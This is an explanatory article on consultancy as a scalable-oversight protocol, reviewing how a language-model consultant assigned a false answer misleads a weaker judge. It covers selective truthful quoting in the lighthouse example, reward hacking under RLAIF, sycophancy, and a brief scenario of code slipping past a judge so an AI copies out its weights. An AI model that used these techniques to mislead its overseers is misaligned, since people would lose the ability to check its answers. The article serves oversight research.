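# Consultancy as a scalable oversight protocol, and how a consultant can mislead its judge

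## What is consultancy, and why do researchers use it?

Consultancy is a set of rules, or protocol, for questioning an expert who may not be telling the truth. A judge who cannot settle a question alone talks to one better-informed expert, the consultant, who argues for one of two possible answers. The consultant's answer is assigned at random, so it is false about half the time, and the judge does not know when. After some rounds of questions and replies, the judge decides which answer to believe. The consultant is usually a large language model and the judge is a person or a weaker model, though the first experiments also had human consultants. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, devised the protocol as a comparison for AI debate, in which two experts argue against each other. Researchers still use it that way, as Carro, Mester and colleagues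 (2026) did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the consultant and people without expertise in the topics as judges.

### Supervising answers that the supervisor cannot check

Training an AI system on feedback requires a person or system that can tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of task by how much a person can do. In the first, people can do the task themselves, such as labelling a photograph, so a system can learn by copying them. In the second, people can recognise good work even if they can't produce it. For example, hardly anyone could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can recognise a good one. In the third, a person can't say whether an answer is right even after reading an explanation of it. Scalable oversight is the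 problem of supervising AI systems on this third kind of task, which can be quite ordinary. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives two examples: evaluating a literature review, which takes more time than a supervisor may have, and confirming the solution to a graduate-level physics problem, which takes expertise.

The standard way of training on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the version described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and says which is better. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each clip a score r, and the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 to clip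 2 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), so a clip that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The agent then trains to maximise the predicted score. This takes little human time, and about an hour was enough to teach an agent to do a backflip. With language models, the person compares written answers instead of clips. In RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model judges instead of a person.

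Such training rewards a model for winning the judge's approval. Michael and colleagues argue that if the people giving feedback cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Reward hacking means learning to earn a high reward through the judge's errors instead of by doing the task well. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The reward kept rising, but the share of correct solutions peaked early and then fell.

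Debate is one proposed remedy. In the version Irving and colleagues describe, two AI agents each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose flaws in the other's case. In their example, about where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can weigh the point once somebody raises it. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether that holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

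An experimenter who wants to know how much the opponent contributes needs a version of the game without one. Consultancy is that version.

### One session, step by step

Many of the experiments use a hidden-passage task to create a knowledge gap between expert and judge. The expert can read a long story that the judge cannot see. The judge gets a question about the story, two candidate answers, and any quotations the expert chooses to supply. Software checks that the quotations are verbatim, so the expert can quote selectively but cannot make up quotations.

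In an invented example, a judge must decide why a lighthouse keeper puts out his lamp on a winter night. Answer A is that he is running short of oil. Answer B, the correct one, is that he wants his brother, a smuggler, to land unseen. The judge has no idea which is correct and starts at 50% for each. The coin flip assigns answer A to the consultant, who has read the whole story and knows that B is correct, but must argue that the keeper was saving oil.

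The consultant first explains that the keeper has just counted his supplies, and quotes him as saying, "Eleven cans, and no boat before March." The judge moves to 70% for A and asks whether anyone else was near the lighthouse that night. The consultant answers that the keeper was alone and quotes a description of an empty sea, which belongs to the previous afternoon. The judge asks to see what happens right after the lamp goes out. The consultant quotes the keeper's walk down the stairs and stops one sentence before the brother's boat appears. All three quotations are genuine. The judge settles on 80% for A and ends the session.

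That 80% is the judge's credence, the probability the judge gives to an answer. Michael and colleagues score a debater by taking log₂ of the judge's final credence in the debater's answer. By the same rule, this consultant scores log₂ 0.8, or −0.32. The best possible score is zero, and an expert who leaves the judge at 50% gets −1. The judge's own score is log₂ of the credence in the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every decision to continue. This judge gave 20% to B, the correct answer, and continued twice, so the judge's score is −2.32 − 0.10 = −2.42.

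Suppose the coin had come up B instead. The consultant could have quoted the landing straight away, and a judge who stopped there at 95% would have scored −0.07, as would the consultant. So the consultant, whether a person or a model, gains by informing the judge when defending the truth, but gains from the judge's mistake when defending a falsehood. The judge has to work out which the consultant is defending.

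The logarithm gives the judge a reason to report its true belief. A judge who thinks an answer is 80% likely to be correct can expect an average score of −0.72 from reporting 80% and −0.92 from reporting 95%, because the log score penalises confident mistakes so heavily. A scoring rule is strictly proper when only reporting one's true belief maximises the expected score. The Brier score, which adds up squared errors, is also strictly proper. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) use it in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, with a minus sign so that higher is better. On their version, 80% on the correct answer scores −(0.2² + 0.2²) = −0.08, and 80% on the wrong answer scores −(0.8² + 0.8²) = −1.28. They prefer it in practice because the worst possible Brier score is −2, whereas a judge who puts 0% on the correct answer gets a log score of minus infinity, which makes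 any average that includes it minus infinity too.

### The rules of 2023 and their later variants

In the original rules, judge and consultant alternate speeches and the judge alone decides when to stop. Without the 0.05 penalty for continuing, a judge could keep asking for more of the story until the consultant had revealed all of it, leaving no expertise gap to study. The penalty is small enough that a judge who is 90% confident and expects one more round to raise that to 92% still scores better by continuing.

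A debater may write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotation. A consultant may write twice as much, up to 1,500 characters with 500 of quotation. Since a debate has two debaters, the judge gets the same allowance of argument and evidence per round under either protocol, so debate's better results can't be explained by the judge having more to read. The stories average 27,700 characters, so the quotations in a round of either kind can reveal at most about 1.8% of the text. Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of reading comprehension questions, and kept those that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but all readers got right with unlimited time. The judges' starting credences were between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates, which suggests that they had very little to go on except what the experts told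 them.

Later researchers changed much of this setup, which matters when comparing results. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, fixed the length at three rounds. They kept the total text equal by allowing 300 words for each consultant's argument and 150 for each debater's. Instead of flipping a coin, they ran every question twice, once with the consultant arguing for each answer, so exactly half of the sessions are dishonest. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did the same and added tasks without hidden passages, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. In these tasks, the judge sees everything the consultant sees but is a weaker model. Arnesen and colleagues removed the judge's questions, so the judge reads two speeches from the consultant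 and gives a verdict.

Experimenters also differ in how suspicious they make the judge. In their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warned the model that questions the consultant that the consultant "might not be truthful or honest". They told the consultant that it does not matter whether its assigned answer is correct.

### Why assign the answer by chance?

Michael and colleagues used the coin flip because they wanted a worst-case version of RLHF. In RLHF, as in consultancy, a person without expertise deals with a single expert whose word they cannot rely on. Models trained with RLHF already show some sycophancy, telling people what they seem to want to hear, but this dishonesty arises as a side effect and may be hard to detect. When a consultant is instructed to defend the wrong answer, the experimenter knows which sessions are dishonest and can count how often the judge is fooled.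 In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) called consultancy "the stand in for RLHF".

The even split also makes consultancy comparable with debate. In a debate between opposite answers, one side is always right, and a judge who knows nothing starts at 50/50. If a consultant defended the correct answer nine times in ten, a judge could reach 90% accuracy by always agreeing, and that figure would measure the consultant's honesty rather than the judge's discernment. With an even split, always agreeing gives 50%, the same as guessing, because the mere fact that a consultant defends an answer is no evidence that it is correct. Any accuracy above 50% has to come from what the judge already knows or from what the consultant says and shows.

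This second argument seems sound, but consultancy resembles RLHF less closely than the name "stand-in" suggests. A model in RLHF training produces its own answer, and on many questions it will be right far more than half the time, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge. The person giving feedback also doesn't usually cross-examine the model before scoring it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore represent RLHF with a different protocol, which they call Propaganda, in which the judge reads one argument for one answer and gives a probability. The RLAIF baseline that Kenton and colleagues used in 2026 is similar in that the judge reads a single worked solution, but the model writing it chooses the answer itself. Michael and colleagues allowed questions because they thought interaction would help the judge, making consultancy a stronger and more realistic baseline. Later experiments cast doubt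 on whether interaction does help the judge.

Kenton and colleagues also raised the concern in 2024 that consultancy is too easy to beat, referring to their own results, in which debate did better on every task. In half of consultancy sessions, the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer, whereas a judge in a debate always hears the case for the right one. This probably makes judges in consultancy less accurate. Beating consultancy is therefore weak evidence for debate unless judges also do better with debate than with no expert at all.

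For this reason, most studies include other protocols alongside consultancy. In the simplest, a naive judge answers without hearing anyone. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the consultant choose which answer to defend, arguing that this can work even with an untrustworthy AI if training makes its answers as convincing as possible. In the double consultancy of Arnesen and colleagues, the judge reads a case for each answer side by side, but neither case replies to the other. Since the judge hears both sides in double consultancy and in debate, any advantage of debate must come from rebuttal. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) similarly uses double consultancy to separate the benefit of having two advisers from the benefit of letting them talk to each other.

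| Protocol | Who speaks to the judge | Who picks the answer to defend | Can the judge ask questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive judge | Nobody | Nobody | No |
| Single-argument protocol | One expert, once | The experimenter | No |
| Consultancy (assigned) | One expert, over several rounds | Chance, or the experimenter running both answers | Yes, in most versions |
| Open consultancy | One expert, over several rounds | The expert | Yes, in most versions |
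| Double consultancy | Two experts, or one model in both roles, without replies to each other | The experimenter, one answer for each case | No |
| Debate | Two experts who reply to each other | Usually the experimenter, one answer for each expert | In some versions |

From here on, "consultancy" without a qualifier means the assigned kind.

### An answer now, or a reward for training

People want these protocols for two purposes, and a protocol can be good for one and bad for the other. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish overseeing a system in use, where the aim is to catch false answers, from training a system, where the aim is to make honesty the policy that earns the most reward.

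The first aim is more familiar because it arises in ordinary chatbot use. Someone asks a chatbot a question, reads the reply, questions a doubtful point and decides whether to accept the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this exchange has the structure of consultancy, with the person as the judge. That person cares about accuracy, meaning how often they end up believing the right answer.

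In training, the judge's verdict is used as a reward that strengthens or weakens whatever the model just did. Arnesen and colleagues, for instance, reward each speech according to how confident they expect the judge to be in the speaker's side at the end. Irving and colleagues note that after training, one could skip the debate and just take the answer. A protocol's value for training depends on whether true answers receive more reward than false ones. Most published experiments prompt existing models to play the roles, without training them, and measure the judge's accuracy, which Kenton and colleagues in 2024 describe as a proxy for how useful a protocol would be as a training signal.

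The judge's accuracy can be a poor proxy for whether training would reward the truth. Suppose a judge always finishes 90% confident in the consultant's answer when it is true, and 60% confident when it is false. The judge sides with the consultant every time, so if consultants defend the truth in half of the sessions, it is right half the time, no better than a coin flip. Yet the truthful consultant's reward is log₂ 0.9, or −0.15, and the lying one's is log₂ 0.6, or −0.74, so training on this judge's verdicts would still push a model towards the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a model chooses its own answer and the judge believes it completely, whatever it says. Current models mostly choose correctly on questions they can solve, so the judge's accuracy will look excellent, even though a lie would have brought the model the same reward.

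## Does consultancy reward truth less than having no adviser?

Consultancy rewarded truth far less than having no adviser in the one benchmark built to measure this. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who presented the benchmark at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, had a weak model judge school mathematics problems. Working alone, the model gave true answers 62 percentage points more credence than false ones. When it questioned a consultant, its credence was only 14 to 18 points higher for a truthful consultant than for a lying one. These figures come from one judge model and one set of easy problems. They also depend on an unusual measure, which the researchers chose because they distrust accuracy as a measure.

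### Why not count correct verdicts?

A judge can reach high accuracy just by believing a capable model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) addresses this problem with much newer models. In its experiments, a stronger model wrote solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. The paper avoids plain accuracy because that measure "would reward judges that default to one verdict". *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post by the same researchers, gives the example of a judge that always agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on the logic puzzles. That judge would be right 60.8% of the time, because Opus was, but it would never catch a wrong solution.

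Accuracy can also understate an improvement. On the programming problems, the stronger of two Qwen models wrote correct solutions 73.7% of the time. Replacing open consultancy with a form of debate raised the judge's accuracy by 7.6 points. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct solutions the judge accepts and the share of incorrect ones it rejects, rose by 14.3 points. Accuracy rose less because the judge had mainly become better at catching wrong solutions, which made up only about a quarter of the total.

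Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also objected that earlier researchers had designed their experiments around debate, which made the results hard to compare with those from other protocols. They wanted a number that anyone could compute for any protocol in which a judge scores an expert.

### The agent score difference

Their number is the agent score difference, or ASD: the score an expert earns by arguing for the true answer minus the score it earns by arguing for the false one. To measure it, an experimenter runs each question twice, with the expert on a different side each time. Let t be the judge's final credence in the true answer when the expert defends it, and f the judge's final credence in the false answer when the expert defends that. With logarithmic scoring,

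ASD = ln t − ln f.

If the truthful expert makes the judge 80% confident in its answer and the lying expert makes the judge 60% confident in its answer, the ASD is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or 0.29. (These are natural logarithms, whereas the 2023 experiments used base 2.) If the judge believes both experts equally, whether at 60% or 99%, the ASD is zero and lying is rewarded as much as telling the truth. If the ASD is negative, lying is rewarded more.

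Taking a difference also removes some of the judge's biases. *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems* (2024), a forerunner of the benchmark, found signs that judges favour models similar to themselves. For example, when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge, it sided most often with the debater that was also GPT-3.5 Turbo. If a judge likes an expert's style, that expert scores higher on both sides of a question, so most of the effect cancels out.

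For their published results, the researchers used the Brier score. Written out, their Brier formula for ASD combines four squares, and most of it cancels:

ASD = [t² − (1 − t)²] − [f² − (1 − f)²] = (2t − 1) − (2f − 1) = 2(t − f).

So this ASD is twice the difference between the judge's credence in a truthful expert's answer and its credence in a lying expert's answer. It ranges from −2 to 2, and is 0.4 in the example of 80% and 60%.

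A naive judge has no adviser, so its credence doesn't depend on which answer an expert would have defended. If its credence in the true answer is p, then t = p and f = 1 − p, and the ASD is 4p − 2. That is 0 for a judge at 50% and 2 for a judge who is certain of the true answer. The same formula applies to a debate, because one verdict determines both debaters' scores.

The Brier ASD contains no more information here than the judge's average credence in the truth. When an expert defends each answer equally often, that average, m, is halfway between t and 1 − f. Rearranging gives 2(t − f) = 4m − 2, so m determines the ASD. The ASD still improves on accuracy, which ignores the judge's confidence.

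The credence gap t − f is also closely related to Youden's J, a measure from medical testing. J is the share of sick people a test flags minus the share of healthy people it flags. Elasky and colleagues adopted J for their data after a reader objected that their main measure favours judges who split their verdicts evenly, even if those judges are guessing. For a judge, J is the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect answers the judge accepts. It is zero for a judge who guesses or accepts everything. With credences in place of yes-or-no verdicts, J becomes t − f, which is half of the Brier ASD.

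The choice between logarithms and squares affects which improvements count most. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a correct one, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward. The Brier formula gives the two mistakes equal weight. Raising t from 80% to 90% and lowering f from 20% to 10% each add 0.2. In the logarithmic version, the first change adds 0.12 and the second adds 0.69.

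In the Brier version, a training run would normally score each session by itself, giving the expert −2(1 − t)² for defending the truth and −2(1 − f)² for defending the falsehood. The difference between those scores is 2(t − f)(2 − t − f) rather than 2(t − f), which in the example of 80% and 60% is 0.24 instead of 0.4. The two formulas agree when t and f add up to 1, as they always do for a naive judge or a debate. They need not add up to 1 in consultancy, because a credulous judge can end up at 80% for whichever answer it hears defended. If the benchmark's software scores sessions separately, its consultancy figures must therefore be converted into credences differently.

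### One hundred school mathematics problems

The researchers took 100 questions from GSM8K, a dataset of word problems for schoolchildren, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a plausible wrong answer to each. They asked for misunderstandings rather than arithmetic errors, because some of the experts would have calculators. In an invented example, a baker sells 12 loaves on Monday, 4 more than on Sunday, and the question is how many he sold over the two days. The correct answer is 20, but someone who reads the comparison backwards would think he sold 16 on Sunday and answer 28. Sonnet had to draft at least three wrong solutions, discard any with an absurd result, such as a negative height, and match the style of the correct solution, so that the judge could not spot the wrong one without doing the mathematics.

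GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged every session. The five experts were Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without a calculator, Claude 3.5 Haiku with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. Sonnet sometimes defended wrong answers it had devised itself. The judge could read the whole problem, so the experts' advantage was their greater ability and, for some, the calculator. These models all date from 2024 and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

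The researchers tested the naive judge, the single-argument protocol, and four versions each of consultancy and debate. Both consultancy and debate ran for either two or four turns. In consultancy, either the judge or the consultant opened, while in debate the debaters spoke either in sequence or simultaneously. At the end, the researchers prompted the judge for only the symbol of the answer it favoured. The credences presumably come from the probability the model gave to each symbol, which is not quite the same as a considered statement of confidence.

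The table shows the results. The credence gap is half the ASD, expressed in percentage points.

| Protocol | ASD | Credence gap, t − f | Expected judge score | Slope against persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive judge | 1.235 | 62 | −0.238 | none |
| Single argument | 1.229 | 61 | −0.341 | 12.1 |
| Consultancy, judge opens, 2 turns | 0.367 | 18 | −0.545 | −1.7 |
| Consultancy, judge opens, 4 turns | 0.283 | 14 | −0.626 | −7.2 |
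| Consultancy, consultant opens, 2 turns | 0.348 | 17 | −0.562 | 6.8 |
| Consultancy, consultant opens, 4 turns | 0.327 | 16 | −0.629 | 1.9 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 | 68 to 71 | −0.158 to −0.142 | 0.7 to 2.0 |

A gap of 16 points would arise if, on a typical problem like the baker's, a consultant arguing for 20 loaves brought the judge to 80% credence in that answer and a consultant arguing for 28 brought it to 64% credence in 28. The naive judge's average credence in the true answer was 81%, compared with between 57% and 59% for the judge in consultancy.

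These translations use the formula 2(t − f). If the software scored the sessions separately, the gap under consultancy could be larger, because a judge who tends to believe consultants has a t and f that add up to more than 1. If they added up to 1.4 on every question, for instance, the gap would be 24 to 31 points. But no set of credences that fits the highest consultancy result could produce an average gap above about 43 points. The naive judge's gap is 62 points under either formula, so consultancy's gap is smaller in both cases.

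Kenton and colleagues raised the concern that consultancy is easy to beat because the judge hears only the wrong side in half of the sessions. The single-argument result helps address this concern. That protocol has the same feature, yet its ASD is almost exactly that of the naive judge, so hearing one side can't explain consultancy's shortfall by itself. Consultancy adds a conversation between judge and consultant, which may be the cause, although the consultants also worked from a different prompt.

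### What would a model learn from these rewards?

An ASD above zero means that the truth earns more on average, but does not show how often a model would tell it. To get from one to the other, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a softmax rule, under which a model usually picks the option with the higher reward but sometimes picks the other. The chance that it defends the truth is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × ASD)),

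where β (the inverse of what machine-learning researchers call temperature) sets how strongly the model responds to reward. They set β to 1. An ASD of zero then gives the truth a 50% chance. Putting the average ASDs into the formula, a model would choose the truth 57% to 59% of the time under consultancy, 77% under the naive judge and 80% or 81% under debate.

The rule can also be used to calculate each party's average score if the expert chose its own side in this way. The expected agent score is the expert's average reward, and measures how persuasive the expert is. The expected judge score is the judge's average score over the same mixture of truths and falsehoods. In the earlier example with logarithmic scoring, where the truth brought the judge to 80% and the falsehood to 60%, the expert would defend the truth with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. The expected agent score would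 be −0.35. The expected judge score would be lower, at −0.52, because the judge gives the truth only 40% when the expert lies.

Under the Brier rule, a judge who answers 50% to every question scores −0.5. In all four versions of consultancy in the table, the expected score of the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was lower than that, even though the calculation assumes a consultant who is truthful more often than not. The judge would have scored much better answering by itself. A single argument hardly changed the ASD but lowered the judge's expected score from −0.238 to −0.341, probably because the judge became more confident in its mistakes.

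The percentages for truth-telling are less informative than they look because they assume β = 1, and nothing about real training fixes it at that value. At β = 1, even a perfect protocol with an ASD of 2 would leave the model lying 12% of the time. At β = 10, consultancy's average ASDs would give the model a 94% to 98% chance of telling the truth. A model trained until it had found every advantage would end up truthful under any protocol that rewarded truth even slightly more than lying on every question.

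A small ASD becomes dangerous when the model has another reason to lie. Suppose that finding the correct answer takes extra work, which reduces the model's payoff by 0.5 on the same scale as its score. Under the naive judge, the model would still be 0.7 better off telling the truth after that reduction. Under consultancy, it would do better to skip the work and defend whichever answer was readily available.

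The average may also hide questions on which lying earns a higher score than telling the truth, even without such a disadvantage to honesty. There probably were some, since the average ASD was about 0.3 on a scale from −2 to 2, and on those questions training would reward the lie. The researchers suggest looking at a protocol's worst ASDs as well as its average. In their example, a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge might allow an AI to copy its own weights out of the developer's control.

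### How much weight can one benchmark bear?

The table has no error bars, but its figures allow a rough estimate of the naive judge's standard error. A Brier score of −0.238 means that (1 − p)² averaged 0.119. Since 1 − p averaged 0.19, the standard deviation of the judge's credence across questions was about 0.29. With 100 questions, that gives the naive ASD a standard error of about 0.11. The spread of the consultancy scores is unknown, but an ASD must lie between −2 and 2, so the standard error of their average over 100 questions can't be much above 0.20. Consultancy scored at least 0.87 below the naive judge. Even if its standard error is that large, and treating the two errors as independent, the gap is nearly four standard errors, so an unlucky choice of problems probably doesn't explain it.

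Debate's lead over the naive judge is much less certain. It is only 0.13 to 0.19, or between one and two standard errors of the naive score alone. Since both protocols used the same problems, comparing their scores on each question might make the lead more certain.

Dataset errors could also explain much of debate's lead of 3 to 5 points of average credence in the truth. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found errors in about 5% of GSM8K. One problem introduces ten cattle stalls and then refers to them as twenty. On a question like that, the answer marked as true may be no better than the one marked as false. Errors at that rate could not account for the 22 to 24 points that the judge lost by questioning a consultant.

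Other judges may not lose as much. The 2024 forerunner also used 100 GSM8K problems with generated wrong answers, but had four judges, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, and seven debaters. It measured accuracy, and found debate only slightly better than consultancy and not consistently better than the naive judge. In the 2025 benchmark, debate beat consultancy by at least 25 points of average credence. The measures and some of the rules differ, so the two results don't contradict each other outright. Still, the much larger gap in 2025 appeared with a fifth judge, GPT-4o-mini, and may be largely due to that model or to how the researchers prompted it.

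The slopes are even weaker evidence. They describe how the ASD changes as experts become more persuasive, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude from them that debate makes truthfulness more attractive as experts become more capable, while consultancy does not. All four debate slopes are positive, but the consultancy slopes range from −7.2 to 6.8, negative when the judge opens and positive when the consultant does. Each slope is fitted to only five experts. If their persuasiveness scores lay within 0.05 of each other, a slope of 7 would reflect a change in ASD of just 0.35 between the least and most persuasive. The slopes therefore can't show whether a more persuasive consultant makes the problem worse.

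The most important limit is that the problems were easy. Vendrow and colleagues note that leading models had already reached about 95% on GSM8K, and that some developers had stopped reporting it. GPT-4o-mini did worse here, perhaps because its prompt left no room for working through the problem, but its average credence of 81% still meant that it could answer most of the problems correctly. A consultant could therefore do little to improve its answers and had many chances to argue it out of correct ones.

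Scalable oversight is meant for questions where the judge knows much less. A naive judge's ASD is 4p − 2, so it shrinks quickly as questions get harder. If consultancy's ASD stayed near 0.3, the two would be equal at a naive credence of about 58%, and below that, consultancy would reward truth more than letting the judge decide alone. On a hidden-passage task, where the judge starts close to 50%, the naive ASD is close to zero, so consultancy could improve on having no adviser even if the consultant misled the judge in a large share of sessions.

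## Do other experiments find judges worse off with a consultant?

Other experiments also find judges worse off with a consultant, but mainly when the judges could already answer most of the questions. A Claude Sonnet 4 judge's accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after it questioned a consultant. People whose accuracy started near chance ended with about the same accuracy. The benchmark's ASD figures fit this pattern, since its judge could also solve most of the problems alone.

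The studies measure the change in two ways. Carro and colleagues asked each judge for an answer before the consultant spoke and again at the end, as did Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Kenton and colleagues (2024) instead gave a judge model the same questions with and without a consultant. Asking twice shows which judges changed their minds and in which direction, but some might have done so without a consultant. Carro and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice with nothing in between.

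In the table, the rows on science statements come from Carro and colleagues, and the rows on COVID-19 claims from Rahman and colleagues.

| Judge and material | Protocol | Judgments | Correct before | Correct after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, science statements | Consultancy | 192 | 84.4% | 76.6% | −7.8 |
| Sonnet 4, science statements | Debate | 190 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 |
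| Sonnet 4 given true beliefs | Consultancy | 200 | 92.0% | 75.0% | −17.0 |
| Sonnet 4 given true beliefs | Debate | 198 | 91.4% | 93.4% | +2.0 |
| Sonnet 4 given false beliefs | Consultancy | 200 | 11.0% | 21.0% | +10.0 |
| Sonnet 4 given false beliefs | Debate | 198 | 13.1% | 8.1% | −5.1 |
| People, science statements | Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | −2.5 |
| People, science statements | Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
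| People, COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% | −1.3 |
| People, COVID-19 claims | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 |

### A model that knew most of the answers

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, one true and one false. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. In the true statement, the government banned such flights, which held back an existing market. In the false one, it paid for exploratory research and then lost interest because the idea was not viable. The consultant, Claude Opus 4.5, had three turns of up to 100 words each. It also had to argue from a general view that matched its statement, so it defended the false one as though nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The consultant's only advantage over the judge was that it was the more capable model, since there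 was no hidden passage.

Sonnet 4 was right in 162 of its 192 judgments before reading the consultant's argument and in 147 afterwards. It went from right to wrong 22 times and from wrong to right 7 times (p = .041, after a correction for the number of tests). But its accuracy fell almost as much when it read a debate, in which an opponent answered every false claim (p = .068). The two drops differ by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. So hearing only one side can't be the whole problem for this judge.

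There are at least two other explanations. Carro and colleagues think that Sonnet probably knew many of the facts from its training data. If so, it had little to learn from arguments on either side, which could mostly make it doubt what it knew. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train and test them mainly on answering questions directly. The same could be true of judging a consultant. Neither explanation necessarily applies to every model. GPT-5.2 started from about the same accuracy as Sonnet and improved from 85% to 90% when it judged debates. It might also have done better than Sonnet with a consultant, but Carro and colleagues tested only Sonnet with one.

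The researchers also prompted Sonnet to start with a general belief, such as that humans have or have not built supersonic aircraft, and to revise it only for strong reasons. When the belief was true, Sonnet was right 92% of the time before consultancy and 75% afterwards. When it was false, accuracy rose from 11% to 21%. Each change is significant on its own (p < .001 and p = .008), and both move accuracy towards the 50% that a judge would get by always agreeing with the consultant. Carro and colleagues interpret this as deference to the only advocate, whatever the judge believed beforehand. Debate tended to push each group further towards its starting belief, though neither change was significant. Average accuracy with consultancy fell only from 51.5% to 48%, because the gain with false beliefs partly offset the loss with true ones.

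The gain among judges with false beliefs should be interpreted with some caution, because a model told to believe something false may know better and be playing a part, unlike a person who is mistaken. Of the 22 judgments in that group that began right, 16 ended wrong. Each statement was defended in its own run, so the consultant should have been defending the false statement in only about 11 of the 22. Some of the judges must therefore have given up a right answer that the consultant was supporting, presumably to return to their assigned belief.

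### People judging science and COVID-19 claims

For the human version, Carro and colleagues recruited people without expertise in these fields and told them not to look anything up. Of the 80 who questioned a consultant, 34 changed their answer, 18 from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right, so the number who were right fell only from 41 to 39.

Judging by those numbers, people seem to have deferred heavily to their consultants. If consultants defended the false statement to about half of the 41 people who began right, then about 20 people heard arguments against their correct answer, and as many as 18 of them changed their minds. By the same reasoning, about 20 of those who began wrong heard arguments for the correct answer, and up to 16 of them changed their minds. The 18 and 16 are upper limits because a few people may have moved away from an answer their consultant defended.

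These judges began near 50%, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen as much as that of the Sonnet judge with true beliefs. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the change is wide, from about −17 to +12 points. The gain under debate was significant (p = .028), but the debate group happened to start well below chance, which weakens that result. The two groups' final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, are too close to distinguish with samples of this size.

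Consultancy most clearly affected people's confidence, which rose on average from 57 to 73 on a scale from 0 to 100, while just under half of them were right. After debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose. Sonnet's confidence fell slightly under consultancy, from 85 to 81.

Rahman and colleagues used 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people had stronger opinions. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views of the pandemic and half held sceptical ones. The consultant, GPT-4o, argued for three rounds and could cite scientific sources, and the judge could ask it questions.

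With a consultant, 85 judgments went from right to wrong and 79 from wrong to right. A caption in the paper gives p < 0.01 for the resulting 1.3-point drop, but a difference of six judgments could easily be chance, so the result is better described as no change. The ten-point gap in final accuracy between consultancy and debate is much better supported (p < 0.01).

When the consultant opposed the judge's first answer, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. When it supported that answer, accuracy hardly changed, going from 60.0% to 61.3%. In 83 of the opposed sessions, the judge began wrong and the consultant argued for the truth, and 75% of these (62) ended with the right answer. In the other 140, the judge began right and the consultant argued for the falsehood, and 51% (71) ended with the wrong answer. The truth was more persuasive, but accuracy still fell because the judge began right far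 more often than wrong.

Rahman and colleagues found that judges switched answers in 133 of the 223 sessions in which the consultant opposed them. They write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but these counts suggest compliance more than resistance. When the consultant supported a judge's wrong answer, the judge kept it 81% of the time, so agreement did little to expose mistakes.

The average also combines two groups of judges whose accuracy moved in opposite directions. Accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% among judges with mainstream views and rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. Most of the difference came from sessions in which the consultant argued against a right answer. Mainstream judges gave up the right answer in 61% of these sessions, and sceptics did so in 39%. Perhaps people who distrust the official account of the pandemic are also slower to trust an AI adviser.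 Neither group's change is clearly distinguishable from chance on its own, but the 12-point gap between the two changes is harder to attribute to chance.

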